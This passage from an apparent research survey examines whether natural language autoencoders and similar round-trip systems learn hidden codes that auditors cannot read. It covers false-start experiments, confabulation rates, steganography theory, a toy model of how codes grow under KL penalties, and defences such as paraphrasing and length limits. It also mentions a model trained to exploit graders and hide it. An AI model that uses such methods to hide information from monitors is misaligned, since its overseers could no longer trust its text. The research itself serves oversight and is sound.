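#### An unrelated rewriter in the loop

An obvious remedy is to use the rewrites in training as well as in the test, with an unrelated model paraphrasing every description before the reader sees it. The paraphrase would destroy most of a code based on wording, so the code would add much less to the reward. Using several paraphrasers from different companies would also reduce the chance that a cue survives because a paraphraser shares the target's associations. Kantamneni, one of the paper's lead authors, has said that adding such rewrites to training is reasonable to explore as a preventive measure.

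Paraphrasing during training would take little compute compared with training two language models together. But a paraphrase test would then no longer be informative, since a writer trained this way will pass it whatever else it has learned. Paraphrasing also doesn't remove codes that hide information in the choice of claims. Any accurate paraphraser would keep the remark about rain, just as the hidden wrinkles survived when Gao and colleagues flipped the edited faces.

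A saved copy of the warm-started reader could help check whether later descriptions contain more information in plain language than early ones. It was trained to turn Opus 4.5's summaries into activations and never adapted to later changes in the writer's descriptions, so it can serve as the sentinel that Anwar and colleagues call for. If the later descriptions do contain more plain-language information, the saved reader should also reconstruct activations better from them. If only the jointly trained reader improves, the two models have developed their own conventions, which would need further study to determine whether they are a harmless style or a code. Repeating the test with a reader built from an unrelated model and trained on the same summaries would also show how much the descriptions depend on associations shared only by models related to the target.

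## What happens when the describer starts from false descriptions

The warm start trains the describer in a natural language autoencoder to imitate Claude's guesses about what the target model is thinking. If the descriptions still mostly reflected Claude's habits at the end of training, an auditor would learn more about Claude than about the target. In July 2026, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested for this by altering the guesses and checking what remained after training.

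They used the code that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released, with Qwen2.5-7B as the target, 20,000 documents instead of 100,000, and a limit of 150 tokens per description. Their unaltered run reached an FVE of 0.70, slightly below the 0.75 that Anthropic got with all 100,000 documents.

### Adding a sentence about Carthage

In the first experiment, every one of Claude's guesses ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a line borrowed from the Roman senator Cato that presumably doesn't reflect any view Qwen holds. After the supervised stage, the writer reliably added the sentence to its own descriptions. It stopped adding it completely within the first 100 of about 780 reinforcement learning steps.

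A sentence that appears in every description gives the reader no information about the activation. Without a length limit, it would do little harm, and the KL penalty would even favour keeping it, since the warm-started writer nearly always includes it. But under a limit of 150 tokens, it takes up space the writer could use for words that vary with the activation and so help the reader. Its position may also have mattered, because it came last and would have been cut from any description that ran over the limit.

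Zhang and Turner then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, to make it harder to remove. One guess compared the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. Carthage still appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps, 0.6% after 200, and 2 in 1,000 at the end. Neither of those last two expressed affection for the city, and one was about Carthage College. Unlike the fixed sentence, these metaphors varied with the passage and could have carried some information, but plain words carry it in fewer tokens.

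So training removes some of what Claude adds, but a length limit only discourages text that takes up space. A code that relies on choosing between "big" and "large" needs no extra tokens, so the limit gives the writer no reason to drop it.

### Starting from falsehoods

For the main experiment, Claude had to pick out the important features of a passage and then, instead of stating them, write something related but false. Given an advert for a workshop on arpilleras, a kind of Latin American textile picture, it falsely claimed that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. But it correctly quoted the advert's final word, "wheat", and it got the ending right in nearly every other passage too.

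After training, Claude Opus 4.8 split the descriptions of 1,000 new passages into claims and scored each claim against its passage, allowing partial credit. Zhang and Turner call the claims that pass "plausible" rather than "true" because a claim can fit the passage and still be wrong about what the model computed from it.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reader after the supervised stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
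| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

(The first row seems to measure the reader on Claude's own texts. In a later baseline run, the full round trip scored only 0.35 at that stage.)

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction between the two systems, but 99.3% of the claims from the describer that started with false descriptions were still implausible. An auditor comparing the systems by FVE would have had no reason to prefer either.

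The fall from 21% to 7.6% is arguably more worrying, because it happened under the normal training recipe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly flat rate of false claims in their own models. The descriptions from their Opus 4.6 NLA were also far more accurate, even though its FVE was only 0.61: 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were correct.

One likely reason for the fall is that the reconstruction score gives credit for near misses. Suppose the writer can identify the subject of a passage as a traditional textile craft but not which one. The description "a craft" is true but vague. If the writer guesses "Portuguese embroidery" instead, the description is false but may bring the reader's vector closer to the original. The false description would then get a higher reconstruction score, even though the judge would rate the true one higher.

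Zhang and Turner's study is limited because it used one small, rather dated model and a fifth of the usual documents. They also report only one run of each version, so a gap of 0.02 in FVE could be chance. The judge was a language model too. It gave nonsense a score of zero, and the small model that wrote the descriptions produced plenty of it (one description includes the phrase "requiring an exercer"), so some of the failed claims were probably garbled rather than false.

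### Later reruns of the normal recipe

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They trained NLAs with the normal warm start for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters. As the FVE rose, the share of claims that the passage contradicted or didn't support also rose, as did the number of writing faults. By the end of training, 78% to 84% of claims lacked support. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the share was 76% to 93%.

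Lek and colleagues also measured how much an outsider could learn from the descriptions. They asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had not trained with the writer, questions about each passage, such as who lent a book to whom. DeepSeek was given either the right description or the description of a closely related passage with a different answer. The advantage of the right description, measured in log-probability, roughly doubled in the first few hundred updates, so the descriptions became more useful to an outsider even as they became less accurate. A purely private code would not have helped DeepSeek, so many of the false details probably convey information through associations that other models share.

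Changing the reward reduced unsupported claims. The ordinary reward depends on the reader's single best guess at the activation, so the writer may get no reward for ruling out possibilities if that guess stays the same. Under the alternative, the reader also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to help remove the noise, which rewards the writer for ruling out possibilities. The rate of unsupported claims ended at 72% instead of 84% for Qwen, 61% instead of 78% for Gemma, and 73% instead of 81% for Apertus, with similar usefulness on average. These rates are still high, and Lek and colleagues didn't test the new reward on a writer that started from false descriptions.

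### Two explanations for the high score

Zhang and Turner suggest two ways that almost entirely false descriptions could score 0.68.

The first explanation is that a few true fragments account for most of the reconstruction. The false-start descriptions still tend to get the end of the passage right. In the released Gemma NLA, the final paragraph, which discusses the last token, matters most to the reconstruction. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA using only the last paragraph of Claude's normal guesses, and it reached 0.67 after 540 steps.

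A quick follow-up experiment dropped the descriptions and trained the writer to quote the last 64 tokens of the passage. It did this badly, and the round trip scored 0.19 after the supervised stage. Reinforcement learning raised that to 0.67 as well. By then the writer produced loose imitations of the passages. Given a text by Aristophanes on learning from one's enemies, it wrote about friendship in a similarly old-fashioned style and ended by repeating the passage's closing words.

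In these runs, quite different kinds of text earned nearly the same score. It is unclear how much of the score comes from the quoted ending, because reinforcement learning could have put other information into the last paragraph. Training a reader on only the last word or two of each passage would test this directly. A reader given all 64 of the real closing tokens reached 0.81. If the final word alone gave a score close to 0.68, the false claims would explain little of the result.

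The second explanation is that the false claims vary with the passage in a pattern that the reader learns. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A model with a preference for owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists develops the same preference, although the numbers don't mention owls. Claude might similarly favour one kind of false claim for passages about textile workshops and another for passages about exercise routines.

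The comparison is loose because, in the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, preferences generally passed only between models built on the same base model, whereas here Claude wrote the texts and Qwen learned from them. But the second explanation doesn't depend on that kind of transfer. The reader trained on thousands of activations paired with false texts, so it could learn a regular link between them through ordinary training.

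Only this second explanation involves a hidden code. If the reader relies on the quoted ending, the information is in the overt meaning, where anyone can read it, and the false claims are clutter that may mislead the auditor. If "Portuguese fishing villages" has come to stand for Latin American textiles, the reader recovers information that the overt meaning contradicts. The boundary is a little blurred, since a person who has learned to distrust the details could still guess from the fishing villages that the passage is about a traditional craft.

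To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could replace the false claims with equally false ones, as with the white jacket and the red scarf, while keeping the quoted ending the same. Portuguese fishermen might become Spanish shepherds, for example. If the FVE fell, they could give both versions to a reader that had never trained with this writer. An equal fall for that reader would suggest ordinary associations, while a fall only for the writer's own partner would suggest a code. Zhang and Turner did not run this test, but others have tried its two main parts on different NLAs.

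### Changing one claim, then changing the reader

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) audited the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by altering one specific claim at a time and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. Of 1,517 claims, only about 2% made a noticeable difference when altered (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on how large a drop in reconstruction quality counts as noticeable). Paraphrasing the description did little damage, but masking its content words made the reconstruction collapse.

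This suggests that the score depends on the gist and not on individual details, which is evidence against a code in which particular false claims stand for particular facts. But the test isn't very sensitive. A related check on a topic known to be in the activation detected it only 28% of the time, so Dingeto treats 2% as a lower bound. Changing claims one at a time would also miss a code spread over several of them. The NLA tested also had a normal start, not one from false descriptions.

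Dingeto found much stronger evidence of codes in an artificial setting. The passages were short stories or marketplace scenes made by filling the slots of a template, so Dingeto knew the true value of every slot. The target had processed only some of the slots by the point where Dingeto took the activation, but the toy writer gave a value for every slot.

In all five runs with standard training, the writer and reader developed what Dingeto calls private codes: false wording that the reconstruction depended on. One of these codes used a slot that the target had not yet read, so the stated value could not have described anything in the activation. Dingeto then replaced the reader with one that had never seen this writer's output. On the coded slots, the share of claims that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims still mattered, which suggests that the drop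 did not happen merely because the new reader was weaker.

This is the clearest case so far of an activation describer and its reader using a hidden code. The setting made this easy, though, because the writer had to fill a slot it had no information about and so could choose freely what to put there, like the support-desk writer with its remark about the weather. Real descriptions also involve many free choices, but they let the writer leave things out.

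Dingeto got rid of the codes by changing the target model instead of the NLA. The method trains small linear predictors alongside the target so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. New NLAs trained on these toy targets stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. With Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, a new writer got the chosen content right only 44% to 46% of the time, though the control almost never did. The method also requires deciding in advance which facts matter and retraining the model being studied.

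#### A scrambled dictionary

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves that no reconstruction score can detect a change in what the words mean. Take any writer and reader, and let σ be a fixed rule that swaps every possible text for a different one. If the writer's output passes through σ, and the reader first reverses the swap, then

reader(σ⁻¹(σ(writer(h)))) = reader(writer(h))

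Scrambling leaves the reconstruction of every activation h unchanged, but a person reading the scrambled text would get the wrong message. The proof covers any score that depends only on the reconstruction. It doesn't show that training will find a scrambling rule, and in practice the warm start and the KL penalty both keep the writer close to ordinary English. Denamganaï cites the false-start result as evidence that misleading text can score highly in practice, but notes that the false-start pair isn't simply a scrambled version of the normal one.

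Denamganaï also tested the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B with readers from outside the pair. Each test included one true account of a conversation and up to eight altered versions, each with one or two claims changed. The reader had to pick the true account by comparing them all with the NLA's description. A score of 0% meant the description helped no more than one from another conversation, and 100% meant the ranking was perfect.

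For Qwen, the reader from the Gemma NLA did at least as well as Qwen's own, so there was no sign of a private convention. This is weak evidence, because the readers built from the NLAs scored only about 18% at best, and a difference would have been hard to detect. For Gemma, the model's own reader did better than Qwen's when the true account appeared in its original wording, which suggests that some conventions had developed.

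A separate language model acting as the auditor also did poorly, scoring 12% from Qwen's descriptions and about 25% from Gemma's, but 92% to 100% from the conversations themselves. Yet readers could usually tell which conversation a description of Qwen's activations came from when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the same distinction, arguing that a sentence can identify an activation while explaining it wrongly.

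### A warm start without Claude's guesses

If Claude's guesses were the main source of false details, an NLA that started from something else should produce fewer. Chalnev's independent version, which used the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, offers a rough comparison. Its writer was first trained on about 50,000 examples, a mixture of questions about activations and predictions of nearby tokens. It then went through 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with four candidate descriptions per activation and a KL penalty.

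The descriptions often got the topic and local situation right but the particulars wrong. For a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. Another correctly mentioned subtracting apples from a collection. A third, at a different token, wrote "he" for "she" and guessed at the number of apples. The NLAs that started from Claude's guesses showed the same pattern, so those guesses can't be its only cause.

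As in Denamganaï's tests, the descriptions were much more useful for identifying activations than for learning what was in them. Chalnev turned 1,000 descriptions back into vectors, and the activation nearest to each vector was the one described 95.7% of the time. But a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was more accurate than a model reading the descriptions on all six classification tasks. In identifying the gender of a person in a biography, the probe was right 81% of the time and the model 61%.

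The gap was wider in arithmetic. When the target had just read a sum with a two-digit answer, the description never gave the exact answer in 50 attempts and included its first digit about half the time. A probe found the first digit in the activation every time, so the information was there even when the description left it out.

### Whether descriptions add anything to the input

Even an accurate description may only repeat what the passage already contained. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) raised this problem with earlier methods that use one language model to answer questions about another's activations, on tasks such as naming a country's currency or the sport an athlete plays.

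Li and colleagues compared two methods of describing activations with a model that saw only the input text. With Llama 3 8B, the text-only model and LIT, which trains the describing model, both had an average accuracy of 0.64, while Patchscopes, which needs no training, scored 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model did better than both methods. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations, and another model could answer many of the questions from that reconstruction. A describer could therefore pass these tests by recovering the input text and answering from it.

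In a further experiment, they looked for facts that the target model knew but the input didn't state. The answers often reflected the describing model's own knowledge instead. An NLA's writer could do the same. The chronicle's name in the Korean example may come from the target's activation, or the writer may have recognised the subject and supplied it. Chalnev similarly points out that a writer that recovers an arithmetic question might work out the answer itself.

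These results limit what an auditor can learn from the false-start experiment. The judge compared the descriptions' claims with the passage, so even a plausibility of 100% would have shown only that the descriptions were accurate about text the auditor could already read.

Denamganaï asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which can't be determined from the text. Denamganaï established the truth by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations of both Qwen and Gemma, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and auditors working from them recovered little about its influence.

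Anthropic's descriptions of Claude's activations did better, since they mentioned suspicions of being tested that Claude hadn't voiced. But starting from false descriptions has only been tried on a 7-billion-parameter model.

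## How the cases differ, and what each design choice does to the incentive

A hidden code can arise only if the writer gains from it, the reader can use it, and the middle text can vary enough to carry it. The cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Case | Does reward reach the writer? | Does the reader adapt? | Spare capacity | What holds the middle to ordinary usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
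| CycleGAN | Yes, as a gradient for every pixel | Yes | Huge: faint pixel values | Discriminator |
| Back-translation | No | Yes | Wording of a sentence | Writer's earlier training on human translations |
| French-English-German game | Yes | Yes | Wording, plus word meanings if nothing constrains them | Nothing at first, then language and image models |
| DuPO | Yes | Same model as the writer | Wording of a sentence | Strong starting translator, small updates |
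| Early headline writers | Yes | Yes | A few words, once the system samples them | Discriminator or language-model prior |
| Summary Loop and SumOne | Yes | No | Wording of a summary | Fluency model in the first, no KL penalty in the second |
| Reasoning without the question | Yes | Yes, same network | At most 50 to 150 tokens of text | KL penalty |
| Agents' notes | Yes, one reward for a whole job | Yes, same model | About 1,000 tokens of text | KL penalty in MemAgent |
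| Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) | Yes | Yes | Up to 500 tokens of text | Warm start and KL penalty |
| NLAs started from false descriptions | Yes | Yes | Up to 150 tokens of text | The same, but anchored to falsehoods |

The tests varied just as much.

| Case | Closest thing to a test for a code | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | Faint noise and JPEG compression | Reconstruction collapsed, so there was a code |
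| Back-translation | None that reworded the middle text | Reader learned habits that human translators share |
| French-English-German game | Separate image-matching model | Private meanings such as "punk", and the outside model did worse |
| DuPO | None | Translations moved closer to human ones |
| Early headline writers | None that reworded the summaries | Information hidden in word probabilities when the reader received them |
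| Summary Loop and SumOne | Other models used SumOne's summaries | They gained as much as the reader's own relative |
| Reasoning without the question | Three outside models | All three improved along with the trained one |
| Agents' notes | None | Unknown |
| NLAs | Paraphrase, translation, reordering | Small drops that did not widen |
| NLAs started from false descriptions | None for codes; a judge checked the claims | High reconstruction score, 99.3% of claims implausible |

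Most of these systems reward the writer and have a reader that adapts, so those two conditions can't explain why the findings differ. The cases also differ in everything else, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one design choice. Those effects are easier to see in a model small enough to solve.

### When an accidental code grows

At the support desk, the code began with an accidental 55% lean in the writer's wording. Whether training strengthens such a lean depends on how the reward compares with the KL penalty. The toy model below, which is new and unpublished, makes that comparison exact.

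Suppose the writer's wording matches the customer type ("wants" for new, "is asking for" for returning) with probability 1/2 + e. An accidental lean of 55% means e = 0.05, and a perfect code means e = 1/2. A reader trained on these notes gives probability 1/2 + e to the customer type the wording suggests. The writer's reward is the probability the reader gives to the right answer, so a matching wording earns 1/2 + e and a mismatched one earns 1/2 − e.

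The reference writer uses both wordings equally often. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, from a course that accompanies an online textbook, describes training with a KL penalty as a pull towards a "reward-tilted" version of the reference. Here that means multiplying the probability of each wording by exp(reward/β), which gives the writer's best reply to the current reader:

e′ = ½ tanh(e/β)

The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 as x grows. A small lean is therefore multiplied by about 1/(2β) each round and grows only if β is below 1/2. The next table starts from a 55% match and alternates between switching the writer to its best reply and retraining the reader.

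| β | Match after one round | After three rounds | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 50.6% | 50%, no code |
| 0.4 | 56.2% | 59.5% | 85.5% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 81.8% | 97.9% |
| 0.04 | 92.4% | 100% | 100% |

Real training moves in small steps instead of jumping to the best reply, which changes the speed but not the threshold. The threshold depends on the form of the reward. By the same calculation, the threshold is 1 if the writer earns the logarithm of the reader's probability, as in dual learning and in the experiments of Viteri and colleagues.

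Penalties used in practice are far smaller than that. Attia and Fikri used 0.04, and Viteri and colleagues used 0.1. Thinking Machines, which offers a model-training service, applies no penalty by default, and its documentation describes 0.01 as light, 0.05 as moderate and 0.1 or more as strong. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists 0.001 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to Lambert's course notes, the developers of several reasoning models dropped the penalty, including those of GLM-5, who did so in 2026 to make it improve faster.

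The risk is lower than these numbers suggest, because the hidden bit decides the whole reward in the toy model. If it decides only a share s, the threshold falls to s/2. A code for a detail worth one hundredth of the reward would grow only if β were below 0.005, so even a light penalty would suppress it.

#### Normalised rewards and moving references

GRPO can undo that protection, because dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges small differences when the outputs in a group score almost alike. In the extreme case, the outputs differ only in the choice between "wants" and "is asking for". The standard deviation is then about e, so the two wordings get advantages of about +1 and −1 however small e is. If the KL penalty is outside the normalised reward, the threshold disappears and any lean grows. Even with β at 1, the match would jump to 88% in one round.

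In practice, the outputs in a group differ in many other ways that also affect the reward. If the group's rewards have standard deviation σ, normalising them acts like multiplying β by σ. The NLA that ceselder trained gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Its published rewards and FVE fit a plain squared-error reward. Under that reward, a code for a yes-or-no fact that accounts for half a percent of the variance would grow only if β were below about 0.0045. The run used 0.01, so without normalisation the code should die out. If the run normalised its rewards in the usual way, however, the code would grow unless σ exceeded about 0.45, which is implausible when the reconstruction rewards are around −0.1.

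The threshold gives the direction of change but not its speed. One synonym's effect on the score would be hard to separate from the effects of the other differences between eight descriptions, and the 590 steps of that run may have been too few for the synonym's effect to matter.

The penalty's effect also depends on keeping the reference fixed. If training regularly replaces the reference with the current writer, as the settings of Attia and Fikri may imply, each round starts from the lean already reached. In the toy model, any lean then grows at any β. With β at 1, a 55% match reaches 95% after seven rounds, whereas it fades away if the reference is fixed and has no lean. A lean already in the reference also survives, because the penalty discourages moving away from the reference. With β at 1, a reference that matches 55% of the time leads to a writer that settles at about 60%.

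#### Redrawing the wording

Now suppose something between the writer and the reader redraws the wording at random with probability p, as a paraphraser might. The best reply becomes

e′ = ½ tanh((1 − p)² e/β)

and the threshold falls to (1 − p)²/2. The factor 1 − p appears twice because the noise destroys part of the writer's signal and also teaches the reader to rely on it less. Redrawing half of the wordings cuts the threshold from 0.5 to 0.125. With β at 0.04, p would have to be above about 0.72.

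Real rewriters preserve some features of wording more than others. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, researchers translated AI-written sentences into Japanese and back to see which features came from a choice of wording. Rare word pairs became less common for nearly all the leading models. In essays, however, the distance between grammatically linked words stayed the same or grew slightly, and stacks of nouns changed significantly for only two models. So p is high for some features and low for others, and a model could develop a code in the features the rewriter tends to preserve. Using several different rewriters would leave fewer features that all of them preserve.

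Adding noise or paraphrasing can also damage information that isn't hidden. Noise lowered the quality of the edited faces in the experiments of Gao and colleagues and made training unstable for Utz and colleagues. A paraphraser does less damage, but it adds a model call for every text and sometimes gets the meaning wrong.

### Penalties that see only the text

A discriminator compares the collection of the writer's texts with a collection of ordinary ones, so it does not penalize the support desk's coded notes. A fluency score does not penalize them either.

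The theory of steganography explains why a stronger discriminator would not help. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a full version of work first presented in 1998, starts from a story about two prisoners. Alice sends notes to Bob, and a warden who reads them must decide whether they are ordinary messages or contain a hidden one. Cachin measures security by the relative entropy (another name for KL divergence) between the two kinds of note:

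D(ordinary notes ‖ notes with a hidden message) ≤ ε

If the warden must never accuse an innocent prisoner, the chance of missing a hidden message is at least 2^(−ε). With many independent notes, a good test can lower that chance at a rate set by ε. When ε is zero, notes with and without hidden messages have identical distributions, so more notes don't help. Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* likewise concludes that no statistical test can then reliably detect the message.

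Text can match the required distribution perfectly and still carry information. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, prove that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, which is a way of pairing two random quantities that leaves the distribution of each unchanged. At the support desk, half the customers are new and half the notes about refunds use "wants". Both facts hold whether the writer pairs them at random or always uses "wants" for new customers.

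They also show which coupling carries the most information. For hidden messages X and texts S,

I(X; S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X, S)

and the first two terms on the right are fixed, so the best code has the smallest joint entropy H(X, S). For one topic, the customer and the wording have 1 bit of entropy each. Under random pairing their joint entropy is 2 bits and the wording carries nothing. Under the code it is 1 bit and the wording carries 1 bit, the most possible.

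Schroeder de Witt and colleagues built such a system with GPT-2 and measured no difference from the model's ordinary output beyond rounding error. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) points out that their method makes some decoding errors and takes too much computation to be practical with a language model's full vocabulary. The method also relies on a private key that the sender and receiver agree on beforehand. These results prove that a code can be invisible to any check on the text alone, but they do not show that round-trip training would find a perfectly hidden code.

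#### Giving the reference the same input

Cachin also considers the case where everyone, including the warden, knows some outside fact such as the local weather. Security then depends on how much the two kinds of note differ given that fact. If the outside fact is the customer's original message, the support desk's code becomes obvious, because an honest writer uses both wordings for new customers and the coding writer uses only one.

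A KL penalty makes this comparison when the reference writer receives the same input as the writer. Suppose the reference chooses its wording from the overt meaning m alone. For an input x and a middle text z, the average penalty before multiplying by β splits into two parts:

average KL = I(x; z | m) + average KL( writer's overall wording for m ‖ reference )

The first part is the information that the wording carries about the input beyond its overt meaning. The second part measures any general change of style and can't be negative. (Cachin's formula puts the two distributions in the opposite order, but both versions are zero only when the distributions are identical.) Each hidden bit therefore adds at least β × ln 2, or about 0.69β, to the writer's penalty, while a discriminator adds no penalty for the same bit.

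At the usual settings, the penalty is small. With β at 0.04, it is 0.028 per bit, while the code in the toy model adds 0.5 to the reward.

*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* uses a penalty that falls between these two kinds. Its reference is the original model, which scores the generated text without receiving the activation or the prompt. If the writer's probabilities depend on the activation, the penalty grows with all the information in the text, whether stated openly or hidden. It would discourage a code, but no more than it would discourage a true and readable statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the warm-started writer as the reference instead. Facts that this writer would have mentioned anyway add little to the penalty, so it favours them over a code.

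A reference with the same input discourages codes, but it also discourages any accurate observation that the starting writer would not have made. It passes on the starting writer's faults too. Zhang and Turner, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, began with false descriptions, so their penalty kept the writer close to falsehoods.

### Shorter texts

A length limit reduces spare capacity, though it is hard to measure how much there was. Ziegler, Deng and Rush (2019), in *Neural Linguistic Steganography*, had GPT-2 continue news articles while encoding a secret message at rates from about 1 to 5 bits per word. At 1 bit per word, human judges could not reliably tell the sentences from real ones, and newer models should do better. But in this method the message determines what the sentence is about as well as how it is worded. For older methods that make small edits to existing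 text, such as swapping synonyms, the paper cites a capacity of 2 bits per tweet. Grothoff, Grothoff and colleagues (2005), in *Translation-based Steganography*, hid messages in the ordinary imperfections of machine translation, which also suggests that wording can carry some hidden information even when the meaning stays roughly fixed.

Halving the length limit roughly halves the room for hidden information, but a code for one important fact needs only a bit or two. The limit also makes each remaining word more valuable. Writing "new customer" openly takes two words, while encoding the same fact in a choice between two synonyms of equal length adds none. A tight limit can therefore give the writer a reason to hide a fact it would otherwise have stated.

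Limiting length does settle one kind of choice, whether to use the longer or shorter form of a sentence. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* reports an experiment in which a small model learned to turn event records into sentences that each had a longer and a shorter form. With neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty, the model's preference for the short form ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. With any length penalty and no KL penalty, the model preferred the short form almost exclusively in every run. A KL penalty of 0.04 made the shift more gradual.

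A writer that always uses the shorter phrase can't convey information by choosing between phrases. At the support desk, even a small penalty per word would push a writer whose phrasing differs only slightly between returning customers and others to use "wants" for everyone. An established code is harder to remove, because using "is asking for" for returning customers now adds enough reward to offset the penalty for the extra words. The penalty doesn't affect choices between phrasings with the same number of words, such as "big" and "large".

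Readability also suffers. The small model began dropping the optional word "that" in constructions it had never trained on, and LinkedIn's summariser switched to terse notes under a heavier length penalty.

### Passing words instead of numbers

Sampling actual words closes the largest hiding place available to a text system, the word probabilities in which Wang and Lee's writer stored information.

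Sampling words weakens the training signal, because the writer gets only one score for the whole text. Chalnev tried to approximate a gradient through the word choices but had not got it to work, although SEQ³ and the seeded-iterated-learning experiments succeeded with similar approximations. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* also suggests using the reader to work out how much each word in a description contributed.

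The coarse reward that makes Composer's notes slow to improve also makes a hidden code in them slow to develop. Rewarding each word separately would probably speed up both, because it would also reinforce the particular synonyms that helped. A designer making that change has a good reason to add a rewording test at the same time.

### A reader that can't join in

Freezing the reader stops the feedback that makes a small code grow. In the toy model with β at 0.1, an adapting reader leads to an almost perfect code. Suppose instead that the reader is frozen and happens to give 55% to "new" when it sees "wants" and 45% when it sees "is asking for". The writer still learns to match its wording to the customer 73% of the time. But the reader's probabilities stay fixed, so the average probability it gives to the right answer rises only from 50% to 52.3%. Even a perfectly consistent writer could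 not raise it above 55%.

The remaining gain can still distort the text. Laban and colleagues froze their readers and had to penalise repetition and frame filling, which exploited the readers' fixed quirks. A frozen reader also has to be good before training starts. That is a reasonable requirement for a language model reading summaries, but no ready-made model turns descriptions into activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could have frozen their warm-started reader, but it had learned only from Claude's summaries, so kinds of description that Claude never wrote would have earned little reward.

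An unrelated reader shares fewer associations with the writer, so the writer has fewer ready-made codes to exploit. Chalnev raises another reason to try one. When the reader is a copy of the model under study, the writer can score well by guessing the original passage, because similar text puts the copy into a similar state. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* therefore proposes using a separate model of activations as the reader, but notes that this model might recreate the same problem.

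If the unrelated reader trains alongside the writer, though, it can learn a new code as easily as a related reader can. The tests of BabelTele also showed that a model can be unrelated to the writer and still not read like a person. If people need to understand the text, some of the readers have to be people, which is expensive.

### Asking for less detail

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the hidden bit. In the toy model, if the desk scores only the topic, s is zero and no code can develop. SumOne comes closer to this by grading content, while DuPO's reward for exact words takes it further away.

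Grading meaning requires a judge, and a judge can be wrong, as BLEURT was about the hotel sentence. Counting words is cruder but much harder to fool. The choice is even more difficult for activations, because nobody knows in advance which parts of the vector matter. If researchers scored only the parts they already understand, they would give up the main attraction of NLAs, their ability to turn up something unexpected.

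With a side channel, the round trip still requires the detail, but the middle text no longer has to carry it. Chu and colleagues described CycleGAN's difficulty as a difference in entropy between photographs and maps, and proposed adding a fourth image channel to reduce it. At the support desk, the equivalent would be a separate field for the type of customer. The reader could then look up the type there, so the choice between "wants" and "is asking for" would bring no extra reward.

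The writer could put everything in the side channel and neglect the text, so the channel needs a penalty, as it did in StegoGAN. A side channel full of unreadable numbers would also be of little use to an auditor, although its size would show how much information is missing from the text.

Lek and colleagues gave their reader a noisy copy of the activation, which works partly like a side channel. They did not test whether the copy also affected codes.

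### Stopping early

Codes that start from small accidents should appear late. In the toy model with β at 0.4, a lean grows by about a quarter each round, so a 50.1% match takes about twenty rounds to reach 60%. But reconstruction improves fastest at the beginning. Each doubling of an NLA run's length adds the same small amount to the FVE, while every extra step gives a code more time to develop.

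Other damage built up over the same period. Plausible claims became rarer in Zhang and Turner's normal NLA run, and the writing in Anthropic's NLAs got steadily worse.

But longer training also brings out useful information. For the model that had learned to exploit its graders and hide that it was doing so, the descriptions generally mentioned the graders' flaws more often as training went on, with a spike about halfway through that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not explain. Someone who stopped training very early might have missed the hidden motive.

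They also took versions of the Opus 4.6 writer from four points in training and taught each one to answer questions about activations. More reinforcement learning did not reliably produce better answers, and the warm-started version sometimes did best. The best point to stop training therefore depends on how the writer will be used, and the FVE can't be used to find it because the FVE keeps rising. A designer would have to save several versions and test each one for readability, accuracy and the effect of rewording.

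### Codes in the choice of content

Paraphrasing cannot remove a code carried by what the writer chooses to mention, such as the remark about the weather. In the toy model, p is zero for such a code no matter how much the paraphraser changes the words, so the threshold stays at 1/2.

This kind of code can also carry more information. Ziegler and colleagues' contrast between generating new text and editing existing text suggests that choosing what to say offers much more capacity than choosing how to say it. NLA descriptions, which include invented quotations and stray details, leave open many choices about what to say.

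A rewriter can interfere with these choices only by deleting or replacing claims, and it often won't be able to tell which ones are safe to change. Another option is to make the writer fill in the same fields every time. The writer then can't choose what to mention, but can still choose what to put in a field when nobody can check the answer. One of the codes in Dingeto's template experiments appeared in such a field. Letting the writer put "unknown" would remove the need to invent an answer, but somebody would also have to check that "unknown" does not become a signal itself.
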